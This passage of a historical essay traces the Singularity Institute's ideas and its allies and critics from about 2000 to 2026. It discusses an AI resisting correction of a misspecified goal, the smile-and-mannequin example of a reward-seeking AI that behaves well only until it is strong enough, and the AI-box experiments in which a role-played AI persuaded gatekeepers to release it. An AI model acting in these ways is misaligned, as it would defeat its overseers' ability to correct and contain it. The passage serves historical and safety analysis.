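2. If none are, nothing anybody does matters, so this case gives no reason to choose one action over another.
3. If some are, a superintelligence is much better placed than people to discover them.
4. Having discovered them, it will pursue them.
5. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do if anything is.

If *q* is the chance that some goals are right for every mind, then the value of building the AI is *q* times its value in that case, plus (1 − *q*) times zero. The second term is zero, so the argument works for any *q* above zero, which makes it look very strong.

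The zero is a mistake, though. Even if no goal is binding on every mind, people still care whether they and their children live, and an AI that kills them takes from them everything they cared about. The second term is then a large loss, and the size of *q* matters a great deal. Yudkowsky himself later identified a different fault in the fourth step. He had assumed that if something is right, the reasons for it must persuade any mind that understands them.

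He gave up the belief slowly. The *Timeline* dates the change to 2000–2003, and in the 2008 posts he describes himself as fighting a rearguard action against the truth. Around the time the Institute was founded, he began to work on how to give an AI a morality, at first as a precaution in case his argument was wrong. The revised "Singularitarian Principles" show that he could do this while keeping most of his old view.

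Yudkowsky's own work then undermined the belief. He wanted to show that AIs would not rebel like the robots in films, and he argued that selfishness, resentment and the desire for power are products of human evolution, so a designer who does not put them into an AI should not expect to find them there. But the same reasoning applies to sympathy and to an interest in moral philosophy, so an AI would have no tendency to care about people either unless someone built that in.

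Between 2002 and 2004 he also stopped thinking of a superintelligence as a kind of person and came to see it as a very powerful optimisation process, something that steers the world towards particular outcomes, much as natural selection produces eyes and wings without wanting anything. Such a process can aim at almost any outcome, and making it more powerful does not make its goal any better. In May 2003 he warned that people with enough computing power might build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and destroy the world by accident.

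Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 posts about his past to teach others how to change their minds, and he may have made the sequence of events neater than it was. But the surviving documents from 2000 to 2004 fit his account fairly well.

### "Creating Friendly AI"

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published on 15 June 2001, was Yudkowsky's first full answer to the problem and was nearly book-length. A shorter set of guidelines for other AI developers had appeared the day before. He defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Because such a system might improve far past the human level, he ruled out any method that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

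He admitted that this definition does not settle which actions count as friendly. He wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, partly because one would be imagining an AI that runs a city's traffic lights and another an AI that runs the solar system. He usually summarised the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant this summary for people, who already know roughly what the words cover.

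Yudkowsky argued that some of the disagreement would disappear once the facts were known. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters believe that driving on the right prevents them, and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. A friendly traffic controller could find out which rule causes fewer accidents and follow it without taking sides. The example depends on both parties having the same ultimate goal, and Yudkowsky conceded that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms.

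His design has a single top goal, the "supergoal", which is Friendliness. The AI pursues anything else, including its own survival, only because it predicts that this will serve the supergoal. But the programmers may describe the supergoal badly. If they give the AI "direct cars to the right" as its final goal and later learn that the left is safer, the AI has a reason to resist being corrected, because changing the goal would send fewer cars to the right.

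Yudkowsky's solution was to make the supergoal refer to something outside the AI, which the programmers are trying to describe and may describe wrongly. He called this "external reference semantics". The AI then treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about Friendliness, and its current description as a hypothesis to which it assigns a probability. Suppose it is 90% confident that its programmers want cars to drive on the right because this prevents accidents. When they report that the left is safer, it lowers that confidence and changes the rule, without counting the change as a loss by its own standards.

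A further layer, "causal validity semantics", is supposed to handle mistakes that nobody has noticed. The AI examines what caused it to have its goals and judges which of those causes were legitimate. It should keep a sentence in its instructions that is there because the programmers thought hard about it, but discard one that is there because of a typing error, even if no programmer ever finds the error. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would act well even if all of its programmers were wrong about what Friendliness is.

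This was an advance on the hope that intelligence would take care of morality. It also identified the problem of making a self-improving machine accept correction, which any designer of one would face. But most of the difficulty now lies in defining "legitimate". A slip of the finger is an easy case, but a programmer's upbringing, religion or ambition may also have shaped the instructions, and the AI needs some standard for deciding which of these influences to keep.

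### Did the Institute turn to safety in 2005?

According to a common account, the Atkinses and Yudkowsky founded the Institute to accelerate AI, and it turned to the dangers of AI only in 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley. The part about the founding is about right. Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, mainly to prevent a nanotechnological war, and his messages from the summer of 2000 are about building one.

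The Singularity Institute was already working on Friendly AI in April 2001, so the date given for its turn to the subject is about four years too late. When it gained charitable status that month, Yudkowsky said in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was studying Friendly AI alongside seed AI and "beginning to evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. The first draft of "Creating Friendly AI" followed within two weeks.

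The statement of purpose on the Institute's Form 990 for 2000 is weak evidence of what the founders had in mind in July of that year. It includes the word "Friendly", which suggests that the turn to Friendly AI came at the founding. But a charity files its return after the end of the year it covers, so the wording may date from 2001, by which time Yudkowsky was deeply involved in the subject.

The account is also misleading about what the turn involved. In the 2001 announcement, the Institute's long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass humans. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, quoted the Institute's description of itself as a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Institute's bulletin for supporters, announced that the new executive director would seek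 resources "to develop Friendly AI". Throughout these years the Institute meant to build the AI itself and to make it safe, and saw no conflict between the two aims.

### Hibbard's critique of the guidelines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote a book on superintelligent machines, agreed with the Institute that such machines were coming and might be dangerous. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) examined the 2001 documents and found that their key terms were undefined. The AI was supposed to work out which influences on its goals were "valid" and "good", what its "programmers' intentions" were, and when they had been "mistaken". He looked for rigorous standards in the longer documents behind the guidelines and found none.

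Hibbard's second complaint was about the definition of Friendliness. In the 2001 design, the AI would study human minds and divide each into a "panhuman" layer that everybody shares, a "gaussian" layer of traits that vary around an average, and a layer of individual personality. It would "converge to normative altruism" from the first two layers. Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could know people well enough to do this. The definition therefore gave the AI's builders no guidance while it was still learning, when they would have to decide what to reward.

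Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded the main point. "Yes, I know," he wrote, and called the document "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he had no such description and said he was working on one. He also agreed that no theory was finished until it specified how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he thought a young AI should not act in the real world, and if it had to, it should do roughly what its programmers told it.

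Yudkowsky set a very strict standard of specificity in this reply, and by that standard the Institute did not yet have a theory of Friendly AI. Readers who found the guidelines vague in 2001 had therefore not misunderstood them. Yudkowsky deserves credit for his candour.

The two men disagreed much more sharply about politics. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to build the most powerful AIs, because they owned the most powerful computers, and to give them goals such as profit and military victory. He thought only a public movement and a regulatory agency could force them to serve everyone. The undefined terms made the problem worse, since a wealthy organisation could define "good" however it liked.

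Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could as easily give it values that represented humanity fairly, and anyone who didn't know how would get an AI that did something else and would die with everybody else. He found it hard to believe that anyone able to master the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He had given up the idea that intelligence would make a superintelligence good, but he kept a version of it for programmers, whose mastery of Friendly AI was supposed to make selfish use unlikely. People can understand a subject deeply and still use it for selfish ends, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence that Friendly AI would be an exception.

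He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs are ordinary tools, that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate, and that a government inspector could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard denied having said most of this. He had never claimed that safe AI would be easy to build or regulate, and he compared the inspector's job to regulating nuclear power. Much of the disagreement was about how fast an AI would improve. A regulator has time to learn from mistakes if AIs spread gradually through society, but may have none in a hard takeoff.

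Later that month Yudkowsky demanded specifics in return. He challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that every previous advocate of regulation had failed the same challenge. Hibbard first answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and then wrote a draft regulation. The challenge was fair, but Yudkowsky's own guidelines did not meet it. He had told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them.

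### Smiles and mannequins

Hibbard thought that safety should instead come from an AI's initial values, and that these should be simple measures of human happiness, which the AI could read from faces, voices and body language. The AI would use reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. He compared the AI to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles and later builds a much richer attachment on these. In the same way, he thought, an AI that began with smiles would develop a full understanding of what makes people happy in the long run.

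Yudkowsky objected that an AI with this goal could satisfy it with a drug that keeps people euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that look happy. Worse, the AI's builders would see nothing wrong until it was strong enough to replace people, because until then the best way for it to produce happy faces would be to make people happy.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent system has a model of the world. He later argued that the Institute was imagining a superintelligence less able than an ordinary person to tell a human being from a doll. This misses the point of the objection, because the AI in Yudkowsky's example can know that the mannequins are not people. It makes them because its goal is to produce certain expressions, which the mannequins have. Knowing that the programmers had wanted something else would change its behaviour only if its goal referred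 to what they wanted, which external reference semantics was meant to ensure.

The baby comparison has a similar weakness. A child whose first values are milk and smiles also has a human brain, with evolved tendencies to sympathy and attachment. Hibbard needed to show that an AI without these tendencies would develop its first values in the same direction.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In May 2004 Yudkowsky published a new theory called "Collective Volition", later renamed "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He now wanted an AI to find out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, rather than find out what is good. He used "volition" to mean what a person would want under these conditions.

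In his simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who hands him box A follows his request but doesn't get him what he wants. Extrapolating his wishes means starting from his desire for the diamond, correcting his false belief, and working out what he would then ask for, which is box B. The helper still has to decide what to do with this answer. She could give Fred box B, tell him where the diamond is, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to check.

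Fred can confirm this result himself by opening the boxes. The other corrections are harder to check. Suppose Fred wants the diamond only to spite his brother, but also wishes he were less spiteful. An extrapolation that makes him more like the person he wishes he were may conclude that he doesn't want the diamond at all. The present Fred might be furious at this conclusion, and opening the boxes wouldn't show him whether it was right.

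The definition also does not specify the order or the extent of the corrections. If Fred first learns everything his brother has done to him, he may stop wishing to be less spiteful, and the later correction then leaves his spite unchanged. If he becomes less spiteful first, learning the same facts may only make him sad.

The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where the results agreed. It would hold back where they were muddled, unpredictable or in conflict, and if it could not compute a reliable collective wish, it would not go on to create superintelligent minds. Yudkowsky had given part of the motive in his 2003 reply to Hibbard. He thought people of the future would almost certainly regard his own generation as barbarians, and that it would be unfair for any one civilisation to fix the morality of the next billion years. An AI that carried out people's present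 wishes would fix morality in this way.

### Hibbard's second critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that the new theory was an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". This was perhaps generous, because although it is clearer to ask what people would want if they knew more than to ask what is good, Fred's case suggests that different ways of extrapolating can give different answers, and the theory doesn't specify which to use.

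Hibbard doubted that the extrapolation would converge. Any prediction of what people would become yields many possible futures with different probabilities, and there might be no collective wish common to all of them. Yudkowsky had foreseen this, which is why the AI was to hold back. But Hibbard asked what would then stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. The Institute was advising people to stay out of politics, so its plan seemed to require it to finish before Google, IBM and the American Department of Defense. If it did, Hibbard expected the government to take over the project. He cited the government's attempt in 1977 to suppress work on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent.

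This was probably his best objection, and it doesn't depend on any view about the philosophy of wishes. A safe design protects people only if whoever builds the first superintelligence uses it. The Institute had one full-time researcher for most of these years and no program under way, so it had little reason to expect to be first.

Hibbard repeated his complaint about the AI's early development. Yudkowsky had replaced the superintelligent mind with a non-sentient "really powerful optimization process", which would do the extrapolating and supposedly needed no values of its own while it developed. Hibbard answered that the known examples of intelligence, human brains and natural selection, both depend heavily on reinforcement, which requires something to count as success. The Institute had still not said what would count as success for a process that could not yet understand humanity.

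Hibbard also questioned the Institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI would keep its goal while rewriting itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Hibbard combined this with an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose that machines based on such systems must be less capable than humans, and concluded that a provably safe AI might also be less capable than humans. The step from Gödel is weak as it stands, because engineers routinely prove useful things about particular programs, and the existence of some unprovable truths doesn't show that the one they need is among them. Most logicians also reject Penrose's argument. Hibbard's complaint that the Institute had published no details of the planned proof was better founded.

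Hibbard and the Institute later moved closer together. In 2012, as Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he published a paper on AIs whose goals refer to their model of the world instead of the reward signals they receive. He intended this design to remove their incentive to deceive themselves, which is related to the mannequin problem. The Institute gave another of his papers its prize for work on AGI safety that year, and he became a research associate there in December.

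## 2005–2009: Allies in Silicon Valley and disagreements with them

On 2 February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had far more people with money and an interest in AI. Over the next four years it gained a rich donor, a yearly conference and a stake in a second AI project, and Yudkowsky's essays began to reach readers outside the transhumanist mailing lists. Most of the new allies thought the Institute had picked an important subject, but they disagreed with it and with one another about what to do.

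Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, was the most important of them. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched other people's donations to the Institute up to $100,000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the start of his significant support to this "Singularity Challenge". In 2006 Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, launched the Singularity Summit, which the Institute held every year until 2012.

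Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the Summits, later praised the Institute for inviting speakers whose views were far from its own, in an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. But this openness worked against Yudkowsky's effort in 2007 to get people to stop mixing up three different ideas of the Singularity, because the Institute was bringing together people with very different ideas under that one word.

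### Why Thiel gave

Thiel explained his views in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with Ronald Bailey for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. They spoke between sessions of the second Summit, in September 2007. By then Thiel was an adviser to the Institute, and he had opened the Summit with a party for about a hundred people at his house.

Thiel said he gave money to worthwhile causes that no market would pay for. He argued that their benefits are spread thinly over all of humanity, while the costs fall on a few. They might take twenty to forty years to produce results, which is too long for a company, and governments and universities find them too unconventional. He called the Institute "a great example", along with research on ageing, to which he had pledged a matching grant of $3.5 million in 2006. This is a good argument for subsidising neglected research in general, but it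 does not show that the Institute's own programme would work. On that point, Thiel said only that its people were really smart.

Thiel was vague about what he was funding. When Bailey asked him to define the Singularity, Thiel described change that accelerates until nobody can extrapolate it. Bailey pointed out that the Institute defined it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Thiel answered that there were "a whole slew of versions", involving computers, enhanced humans, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that it was very hard to know which trend would dominate.

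He also would not put a probability on any of them. He conceded that the idea of a Singularity was "kind of unscientific", because it would be a one-time event and nobody could run an experiment. But he said that nobody in the early twentieth century could have put a number on a communist revolution either, and that people would still have been wise to worry about one. He is right that a danger can deserve attention before anyone can measure it, but someone worried about revolution in 1905 could at least have watched strikes, mutinies and the growth of revolutionary parties, and become more or less worried as they changed.

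Thiel saw Moore's Law as the thing to watch, and thought that if it stopped tomorrow, AI might be delayed by centuries. Yudkowsky regarded AI as a software problem, and thought nobody could use Moore's Law to predict when it would be solved. The Institute and its best-known donor therefore disagreed about what evidence would count against their hopes.

### OpenCog

In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. The project started from code that Novamente had written. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. People occasionally discussed running all the research as one programme, but this never happened.

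Goertzel's relationship with the Institute weakened when Emerson handed over the leadership to Michael Vassar, who became president in 2009. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser. He considered this ordinary for a small organisation and wasn't bitter about it. He credited the Institute's support with getting OpenCog started.

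The grant is hard to reconcile with the Institute's strategy. Yudkowsky had abandoned his own open-source plan by 2001, and in 2003 he had warned that people might destroy the world by building an AI they did not understand. Because anyone can copy open-source code, the Institute could not have controlled who used OpenCog if the project had succeeded. Its leaders may have thought success too unlikely to worry about, or they may have disagreed about how dangerous such a project was. The cooling of the relationship under a new president makes the second explanation a little more likely. By the time Goertzel wrote his essay in 2010, the Institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work.

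### Recruits from two blogs

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talented people. Instead, from 2006 he posted essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong for the readers these essays had attracted. (The *Timeline* credits him with founding both sites.) His collected essays became known as the Sequences.

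Most of the essays teach readers how to weigh evidence, and many have nothing to do with AI. Their central tool is Bayes's theorem, a rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Years later, Yudkowsky gave the science journalist John Horgan an example in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Mormons learn to expect a burning feeling in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. Suppose the odds against the book start at a billion to one. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone would have the feeling if the book were true, and that one person in ten would have it anyway after being told to expect it. Having the feeling then improves the book's odds tenfold, to a hundred million to one against.

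This was an effective way to find recruits, but people who had learned to ask how strong a piece of evidence is were likely to ask the same about the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, is a good example. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell blog post, he wrote that everything he knew about the Institute's subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar. He admired the community's critical thinking and its wish to do as much good as possible, but he thought the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

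### Four outlooks

Goertzel, Kurzweil and Thiel each represented a wider group with its own reasons for being interested in AI. The table compares these groups with the Institute as it was around 2008. The column on Kurzweil relies largely on Yudkowsky's account of how their views differed, which Kurzweil might not accept.

| | The Institute | Libertarian technologists | Kurzweil's forecasters | Pragmatic builders |
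|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | An AI's ability to improve itself | Free people and companies, when governments do not hold them back | A steady acceleration that runs through many technologies | Experiments and theory that develop together |
| Is the outcome good by default? | No | Probably, if free countries lead | Yes | Nobody knows yet |
| Build first or prove safety first? | Safety first | Build, and quickly | Build | Build weak systems and study them |
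| What should the state do? | Little, because no law would delay AI for long | Keep out of the way | The forecast implies no particular policy | Leave room for a collective decision once there is a tested theory |
| Who should benefit? | Everyone | Individuals, who gain control as governments lose it | People who merge with their machines | Everyone who wants to, without compulsion |

Outsiders most often confused the Institute's views with Kurzweil's. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was Kurzweil's disciple, and admitted afterwards that the interview had not gone well. When Horgan later asked how the two differed, Yudkowsky gave him eleven points. He still thought it "just plain weird" to extend Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines. He compared this to strengthening a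 horse with robotic limbs. Engineers could not attempt that until a century after they had built cars, and the horse would still be slower than a car. He also doubted that algorithms copied from the brain would produce the first strong AI, since the first aeroplanes did not look like birds.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that progress had been accelerating. He thought life had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and that productivity in rich countries had stagnated. Thiel became one of the main proponents of this view. The two men could therefore agree that Kurzweil's curves were misleading but draw different conclusions. Thiel blamed regulation and a culture with short time horizons, and wanted to remove the obstacles. Yudkowsky cared about only one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said nobody had a graph of progress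 towards it, so nobody could know whether it was near or far.

He argued that an AI would not stall at the human level. His example was chess programs, which had kept improving after they passed the best human players without needing ever larger investments. This is reasonable evidence that the human level is not a natural limit. It is weaker evidence for self-improvement, because people, rather than earlier programs, wrote the better chess programs.

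Yudkowsky was clear that the future would not be good by default. He told Horgan that a good outcome was possible but would take hard work, and that the people in a position to do that work might have no immediate incentive to do it. Many Extropians were more hopeful. In *Extropianism*, Munafo says they generally believed that superintelligence would solve all the world's problems. But Max More, their best-known philosopher, had doubted in 1998 that AI would leap far beyond the human level. Someone with More's doubts can be an optimist without trusting a superintelligence, because ordinary institutions would have time to adapt.

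In 2007, Thiel told Reason that some aspects of technology were "terrible" and that people had to choose which technologies to foster and which to be careful about. But when Bailey raised Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, Thiel called it "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, evil people would develop them, perhaps in the Chinese military or a terrorist group, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban everywhere. He thought the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard", because free countries were likely to develop the technologies in a more benign way.

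This is very close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2000, but by 2007 he and Thiel were arguing from different premises. Thiel's argument works if a benign builder tends to produce a benign machine. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that a builder who did not know how to give an AI its values would die along with everybody else, whatever his intentions. If that is right, a free country that builds a superintelligence carelessly is no safer than a dictatorship that does the same, and hurrying only makes the disaster come sooner.

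Their views of government overlapped more. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he was not an absolute libertarian, since he wanted some safety nets, but that he would like to make hiring someone as easy as it had been in 1900. If he ruled the world, he would put AI researchers on an island, pay them as well as top hedge funds do, and let them work without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. He did not see how any law he could reasonably pass would delay AI for long. Thiel distrusted government more. In 2007 he credited technologies such as PayPal with weakening the nation-state. According to *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?*, a set of slides by the political scientist Dolgert (2026), Thiel described democracy in 2009 as a fundamental threat and looked for freedom in cyberspace, outer space and new communities at sea.

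Goertzel did not expect a voluntary halt to technological progress either, but he was open to more authority than Thiel would tolerate. The possibilities he listed included an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong. Thiel would presumably have seen little difference between this and the world state he feared.

In 2007 they disagreed least about who should benefit from the Singularity. Yudkowsky's principles ruled out a private Singularity, and Thiel said he wanted his donations to benefit all of humanity. Goertzel hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the same chance, or to remain ordinary humans if they preferred. This was more definite than Yudkowsky's 2004 theory, which would leave such questions to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

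### Whether to release an early AGI

Suppose a company in 2009 has a program with roughly the general ability of a small child. It is useful in a laboratory, and it can read and edit its own code, though clumsily. Should the company release it and learn from what happens?

A libertarian such as Thiel would leave the decision to the company and would probably hope it chose to release the program, since a less scrupulous group might otherwise release something similar. One of Kurzweil's forecasters would check whether the program had arrived roughly when the curve predicted. If it had, the forecaster would expect other companies to have their own soon and one company's restraint to make little difference.

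Goertzel would release it so that researchers could build artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and study how they behaved as well as how they thought. From these experiments, the researchers would try to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would then decide together whether to build something superhuman, pause, or build the Nanny. He worried most that "nasty people" would misuse the early systems.

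The Institute would not release the program, and Yudkowsky would object to running it at all while it could edit its own code. He also did not trust a compromise in which the company kept it isolated and only talked to it. He had tested this idea in "AI-box" experiments. He played the AI, another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out, and the two exchanged typed messages for up to a couple of hours. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. The results show that some gatekeepers give in to a merely human intelligence. But Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on a trained guard.

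The disagreement between Goertzel and the Institute comes down to a few quantities. Let *g* be the chance of a good final outcome with present knowledge. Let *b* be the amount by which studying released systems would raise it, *c* the amount by which theoretical work alone would raise it, and *h* the chance that the early release itself ends in catastrophe. Release is the better choice when

(1 − *h*)(*g* + *b*) > *g* + *c*.

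Suppose that *g* is 50%, that experiments would raise it to 70%, and that theory alone would raise it to 55%. The company should then release the program if the chance of an immediate catastrophe is below about 21%. If theory alone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 65%, the limit falls to about 7%.

Goertzel thought *h* was small because he considered a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He also thought *c* was small because he doubted that theory alone could solve the problem. The Institute had the opposite view of both. Neither side published numbers, and Goertzel said he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence.

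They also disagreed about *b*. A weak AI that aims for smiling faces can behave just like one that aims to make people happy, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard, so its builders may draw the wrong conclusion from observing it. He did concede to Horgan that the tricks researchers find to control less-than-human AIs might also work well on superhuman ones, and that in that case the Institute's work "was never necessary". Researchers can partly check this in advance by testing whether methods that control one generation of systems still work on the next. That requires somebody to build the systems, which is an argument for Goertzel's side.

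The formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting. Goertzel believed that advanced AGI would help cure diseases, and told people who wanted him to stop that they were "killing my grandma". In 2000 Yudkowsky had made almost the same argument about his own grandparents to urge his readers to hurry.

### Thiel's break with the Institute

Thiel supported the Institute for years, and his interests overlapped with those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* records that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013 but, as far as its author knew, had not been active in the community for about a decade.

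Thiel described his change of mind in a talk to the Oxford Union. New Savanna's blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of the passage. Thiel recalled that the Institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little caution. When he reconnected with its people around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before, and he said the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite". For him, this was confirmed by Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which proposed helping humanity to "die with slightly more dignity".

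Thiel's memory fits the Yudkowsky of 1999 better than the Institute he funded. When his matching challenge began in December 2005, the Institute had been working on Friendly AI for more than four years. Bailey, introducing the 2007 interview, described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that AIs would be friendly to humans. But Thiel was right that something important had changed. In 2005 the Institute still meant to build a superintelligence, and an adviser who wanted faster progress could reasonably have thought that they shared a goal.

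In 2025 Thiel described the disagreement in religious terms, in four San Francisco lectures on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ in Christian accounts of the end of the world. In the first, reported by SpaceDaily, he said that the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He also treated tax treaties and financial surveillance as early signs of a world government. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who wanted a world government to stop science.

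The charge is inaccurate about Yudkowsky, who wanted to halt advanced AI, not all science. It is even less fair to Bostrom, because Goertzel listed him in 2010 among the people who knew the Institute's most alarming claim and did not accept it. The part about world government is more justified, since a halt that left out one capable country would achieve little. In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief. The quoted statement did not address world government.

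Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026, then published his argument in *First Things*. A critic in Fortune (2026) acknowledged that he was serious about theology but found that his Antichrist looked exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". This resemblance is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute it. Yudkowsky had similarly told Horgan, who called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, that one cannot settle a factual question by psychoanalysing the people who disagree about it.

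Thiel's most recent statements come from closed-door lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, of which Politico obtained recordings. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he said effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He also accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, and described AI regulation as a path to centralised control. By then he was also at odds with several people building AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a deliberate slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly backed him.

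On the central question, Thiel's views have changed less than the Institute's. In 2007 he thought that only a totalitarian world state could stop a technology, and he still thought so in 2026. But he was no longer willing to treat people who worried about AI as allies. His 2007 remark that some technologies call for more care than others is hard to find in the later lectures.

### One ideology or several?

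The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see much less difference between these groups. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they treat transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one bundle of ideologies, named from their initials. Cosmists hope that humans and their machines will spread through the universe, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and argue that the bundle drives the race to build AGI. Other critics have adopted the label, and Dolgert applies it to Thiel.

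They are right about the social connections. Yudkowsky met his first backer on the Extropians' list. Thiel paid for the Institute and for research on ageing, and later spoke to effective altruists. Goertzel held a title at the Institute while it funded his project, and he chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, whose board included Vassar. These people also all believed that greater-than-human intelligence is possible and would change nearly everything.

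Thiel, Goertzel and the Institute arguably wanted incompatible things. Thiel wanted to accelerate, the Institute came to want a halt, and Goertzel wanted to build small systems and see what happened. In 2010, followers of the Institute told Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail. Dolgert counts Thiel as a member of the TESCREAL bundle, but Thiel now attacks one of its seven parts as brainwashing. In 2007 he was already uneasy with the word "transhumanist" because it suggested running away from being human.

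Gebru and Torres have a reasonable answer to this. People who disagree about speed can still agree that AGI will determine the future, and this shared belief may attract money and talent to building it, whatever they intend. The OpenCog grant fits their account well, since an organisation that warned of AGI's dangers helped start a project to build it. But a single small grant is weak evidence about what drives an industry, and companies are also motivated by profit.

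The claim about eugenics is harder to support from what singularitarians and their allies wrote. Yudkowsky called intelligence the essence of morality, and eugenicists also ranked people by intelligence. But eugenicists decided for others whether they should have children, while Goertzel did not want anyone to be forced to transcend the human condition, and Yudkowsky excluded from the movement anyone who wanted the Singularity only for themselves. Even proof that the movement's ideas descended from eugenics would not settle whether a machine can redesign itself or whether its builders could control it.

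Gebru and Torres therefore describe a network of people better than a shared set of aims. Someone who knew only that Thiel, Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to the bundle could not have predicted which of them would want to release the program with the ability of a small child.

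## 2008: The debate with Robin Hanson

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, whether one AI project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. In a local takeoff, a single project improves its AI so fast that nobody else can catch up with it or resist it. In a distributed takeoff, many competing groups gain power together, though machine intelligence may change the world just as much. The Institute's plan largely assumed a local takeoff. A machine's goals matter more than anything else if it will end up deciding everything, but if thousands of machines share power, the laws and bargains between them matter too.

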